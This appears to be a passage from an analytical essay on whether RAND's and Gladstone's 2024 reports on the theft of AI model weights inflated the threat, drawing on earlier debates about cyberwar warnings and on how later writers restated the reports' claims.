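Political scientists use the term *threat inflation* for attempts by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) applied the term to American warnings about cyberattacks and compared those warnings with the case for invading Iraq in 2003.

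Two of their examples concern Iraq. In 2002 unnamed officials told The New York Times that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the newspaper's story on television, so a claim from inside the government looked as if journalists had confirmed it independently. Officials also grouped nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together as "weapons of mass destruction". Chemical and biological weapons were a more likely but much smaller danger, and the shared label let officials use them to support fears of a nuclear attack.

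Brito and Watkins found similar problems in warnings about hacking. One influential commission had reported that outsiders probed Pentagon computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared these probes to trying doorknobs to see if any were unlocked. In the bestseller *Cyber War*, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake imagined an attack that would derail trains and leave cities without food, but most of the verifiable attacks in the book only made websites unavailable by flooding them with traffic. Clarke and Knake explained this by saying that attackers were keeping their better weapons secret.

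In Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, the security specialist Jeremy Epstein defended the warnings about cyber threats. He agreed that Clarke had made factual errors, that governments classify too much and that contractors were after money. But he thought that demanding numbers before acting on cyber threats was like demanding a public count of foreign spies before funding the CIA. Governments rely on specialists to judge the danger from spies, and he thought they should do the same for hacking. He also treated frequent attempts to break into systems as a sign of danger, just as someone whose doorknob is rattled thousands of times a day probably lives in a bad neighbourhood.

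Epstein was right that a lack of numbers is no reason to do nothing, and RAND consulted experts for a similar reason. But the public can't tell good expert judgment from bad unless the experts explain how they reached it. So Brito and Watkins's demand for evidence that people can examine is reasonable even where nobody can produce statistics.

The sceptics had interests as well. Brito and Watkins were arguing against new internet regulation, and they worked at the Mercatus Center, which generally favours free markets. The centre also published Sean Lawson's *Beyond Cyber Doom*, which warned that stories of catastrophe encourage control, militarisation and centralisation. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) makes the more practical argument that spreading basic protections more widely would help more than preparing for the worst case. RUSI's *AI and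 Cyber* extends the criticism to AI, saying that people are again basing fears on guesses instead of "empirically verifiable evidence and experience".

These critics were mainly objecting to predictions of a kind of destruction that had never happened. Stealing weights would be espionage, and even Brito and Watkins accepted that hackers had spied on government computers. The 2024 reports therefore had much stronger precedents than *Cyber War* did. The remaining question is how far RAND and Gladstone went beyond those precedents.

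### Was RAND guilty of threat inflation?

RAND gave referenced public examples for the great majority of its 38 attack vectors, so readers can look up each case and judge whether the target resembled an AI company. It disclosed that its only evidence for a few advanced state methods was private testimony. It gave much less support for its statement that frontier companies had not fully implemented the measures it called urgent. Outsiders had to take this statement on trust, although Anthropic's own plans later supported it.

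RAND separated routine state operations from the most serious ones, and wrote that even the most advanced states carry out the latter "infrequently". It also advised companies to put one level of protections properly in place before spending heavily on the next, unless they need to move up several levels within a few years. Chatham House gave similar advice about getting the basics right.

The feasibility scores are easier to misuse. Each score is for the most capable attacker in a class against a victim with only basic security, so quoting it without these conditions makes the danger to a well-defended company look greater than RAND claimed.

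RAND's treatment of error was also one-sided. It listed six sensible reasons it might have underestimated the threat, such as unknown attack methods and operations that never became public. A disinterested analyst would have looked for errors in both directions, but the same chapter has no matching list of reasons the scores might be too high. Such a list could have noted that experts may be more likely to remember successful attacks than failed ones, and that an attacker willing to spy on an ordinary company might not risk the same methods against a famous one.

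Like Clarke and Knake, RAND argued that the most capable attackers conceal what they can do. RAND had better grounds, because it could point to state methods that outsiders had discovered only years or decades later. It also did not use the argument to predict a particular disaster.

RAND's 2024 report contains no citation loop like the one over the aluminium tubes. One began to form in 2025, when another RAND study took the complaint about lax security from TIME's article on Gladstone. Gladstone's report, the TIME article and the RAND study all relied on Gladstone's interviews for this complaint, but a reader could easily count them as three separate sources.

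The two 2024 reports may not be fully independent either. Both teams interviewed people from the same few companies in 2023, so they could have spoken to some of the same people. The overlap was probably small, since RAND mostly consulted senior staff while Gladstone relied partly on informal contacts. Nobody outside the two teams can measure it, because both kept some names secret.

### Was Gladstone?

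Gladstone's evidence was much harder to verify. Nearly all of its testimony about security was anonymous, and in 2025 the Harris brothers blacked out many of the technical details. There were good reasons for both decisions, as there often are for classifying intelligence. But Brito and Watkins's point applies here too: a good reason for hiding evidence doesn't make the claim better supported for people who can't see it.

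Planning for a worst case is reasonable if the planner is open about it, as Harris and his colleagues were in 2024 when they argued for a wide margin of safety. The brothers' later claims of routine theft, made to The Washington Times and again in their 2025 report, are a bigger problem because in them the brothers described the worst case as already happening.

Gladstone also grouped unlike things together, much as officials had done with Iraq's supposed weapons. Its key sentence in 2024 was about "IP exfiltration", which covers anything from an idea mentioned at a party to several terabytes of weights. Gladstone had good evidence that ideas leaked, which happens easily. Weights are harder to steal and losing them could matter much more, but the label "IP" makes it easy to use evidence of leaked ideas to support fears about stolen weights. RAND avoided this by limiting its study to weights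 and scoring distillation separately from theft.

As for circular citation, the only reference for the theft claim in Gladstone's 2024 summary was an earlier survey by the same three authors. Gladstone's State Department contract also made the private company's claims look official when The Washington Times credited them to "government-backed" researchers. Cheney had done the reverse, using a newspaper to make a government claim look independent. There is no sign that Gladstone planned for its claims to look official, and the newspaper named the company, so readers could trace the claims to it.

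*Threat inflation* strictly means deliberately trying to alarm people, and the public record doesn't show that Gladstone did this. The brothers appear to have believed what they said. But some of their claims went well beyond the evidence they published, and readers have to correct for this whether or not the brothers were sincere.

### What happened when others repeated the claims

Later writers used the two reports for different purposes. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government might handle three imagined emergencies, including a foreign theft of weights. *Certified Safe* (2024) modelled its approval system for AI on US aircraft certification. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Metta, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how attackers and defenders could use AI. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to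 secure model weights*, called for a partnership between companies and government. The War on the Rocks commentary that relied on Gladstone's second report, *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, was by a political scientist, Arnold (2025).

| Later work | What RAND or Gladstone had written | What the later work says | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | RAND: a thief with the weights could easily misuse the model | The same, in support of an imagined theft | None |
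| Metta and colleagues | RAND: security systems "need to address the range of attack vectors" | AI labs "must" defend against about 40 of them | Slightly stronger |
| *Certified Safe* | RAND: urgent measures "not yet comprehensively implemented" | Current security practices "are insufficient" | Stronger |
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | RAND: no rating for any company | Most AI labs are "only at Security Level 2-3" | New claim |
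| The Washington Times | Gladstone: security "inadequate" against a sophisticated attacker | Some top labs have "pitiful security measures" | Stronger |
| Arnold | Gladstone: states regularly steal weights, according to insiders | Chinese spying "probably" already gives access to weights | Weaker at first |

Wasil and colleagues used RAND's work carefully, telling readers that their scenarios were "merely illustrative" and that they were concerned with what was plausible, not certain. They also recommended placing auditors inside AI companies and holding regular government interviews with employees. Both would produce some of the evidence the debate lacked.

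The word "must" in the paper by Metta and colleagues differs only slightly from RAND's own wording. But RAND wrote that its security levels do not by themselves "imply what security outcomes are required". The attack vectors a company has to defend against depend on whom it wants to stop. A company that aims only to keep out criminals, for example, doesn't need protection from a military takeover.

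*Certified Safe* went further and called current practices insufficient, with some basis. RAND wrote that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. It also wrote that "sufficient security" would require investment well beyond what companies seemed likely to make, but only if AI became much more capable over the next few years. The claim in *Certified Safe* leaves out both the type of attacker and the condition about AI progress. Readers could reasonably conclude that RAND had inspected the companies and found them failing, especially since the proposal uses the risk of theft as a reason to regulate them.

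Gladstone's claims changed in a similar way when The Washington Times reported them. The newspaper's word "pitiful" implies carelessness, whereas Gladstone's staff sources had doubted only that their companies could resist a sophisticated attacker. The newspaper had interviewed the Harris brothers again, so its wording may reflect what they said in the interview rather than what they had written. It named several of the companies whose insiders Gladstone had met, but could not say which company had which problem.

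Arnold's "probably" is milder than the brothers' report that governments regularly steal weights. But a few paragraphs later he calls Chinese espionage against AI labs "an active siege", and nothing he mentions in between justifies the shift from a probable danger to a present one. He adds some public evidence, including FBI statements about Chinese theft and the indictment of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI technology from Google. These support a general concern about espionage, but neither is about the theft of weights.

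Arnold also writes that Gladstone's "extraordinary inside access" was likely due to its relationship with the federal government. But the brothers said they found their AI sources mostly through friends and gossip in Silicon Valley, although government connections may have helped them reach former officials and operatives. Arnold's explanation makes the testimony look more official than it was.

Arnold's article quotes the statement that leading labs "are the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and introduces Gladstone's report in the next sentence, so a reader could easily think the brothers had concluded this from their investigation. According to Fortune (2024), the phrase came from the investor Marc Andreessen, who used it while comparing human-level AI with the atomic bomb and arguing that OpenAI should be nationalised. Aschenbrenner had also quoted Andreessen's assumption that AI labs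 were "fully penetrated". Two separate warnings thus repeated Andreessen's opinion, and neither supported it with evidence of a theft.

Claims about defence can also become stronger when repeated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI company that promised security measures based on RAND's recommendations once its models showed certain dangerous abilities. The company wrote that its controls would make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers, "and eventually state-level actors". RAND was more cautious about the strongest states. Even for SL5, it asked only for a plausible claim that the system would stop most of their top-priority operations. The evaluation gave the company no credit for measurable containment targets because the company had not set any.

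The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states the weakness claim without exaggeration. It says that security varies across the industry and "may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers". It also says that some developers had promised to protect weights from criminals and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. The warning doesn't depend on a theft having taken place.

The forum post put most AI labs at SL2 or SL3, although RAND's report had rated none of them and the post's summary gives no other source. The estimate may still have been close for OpenAI and Anthropic, if the Financial Times's sources were right to put those two companies at or just below SL3.
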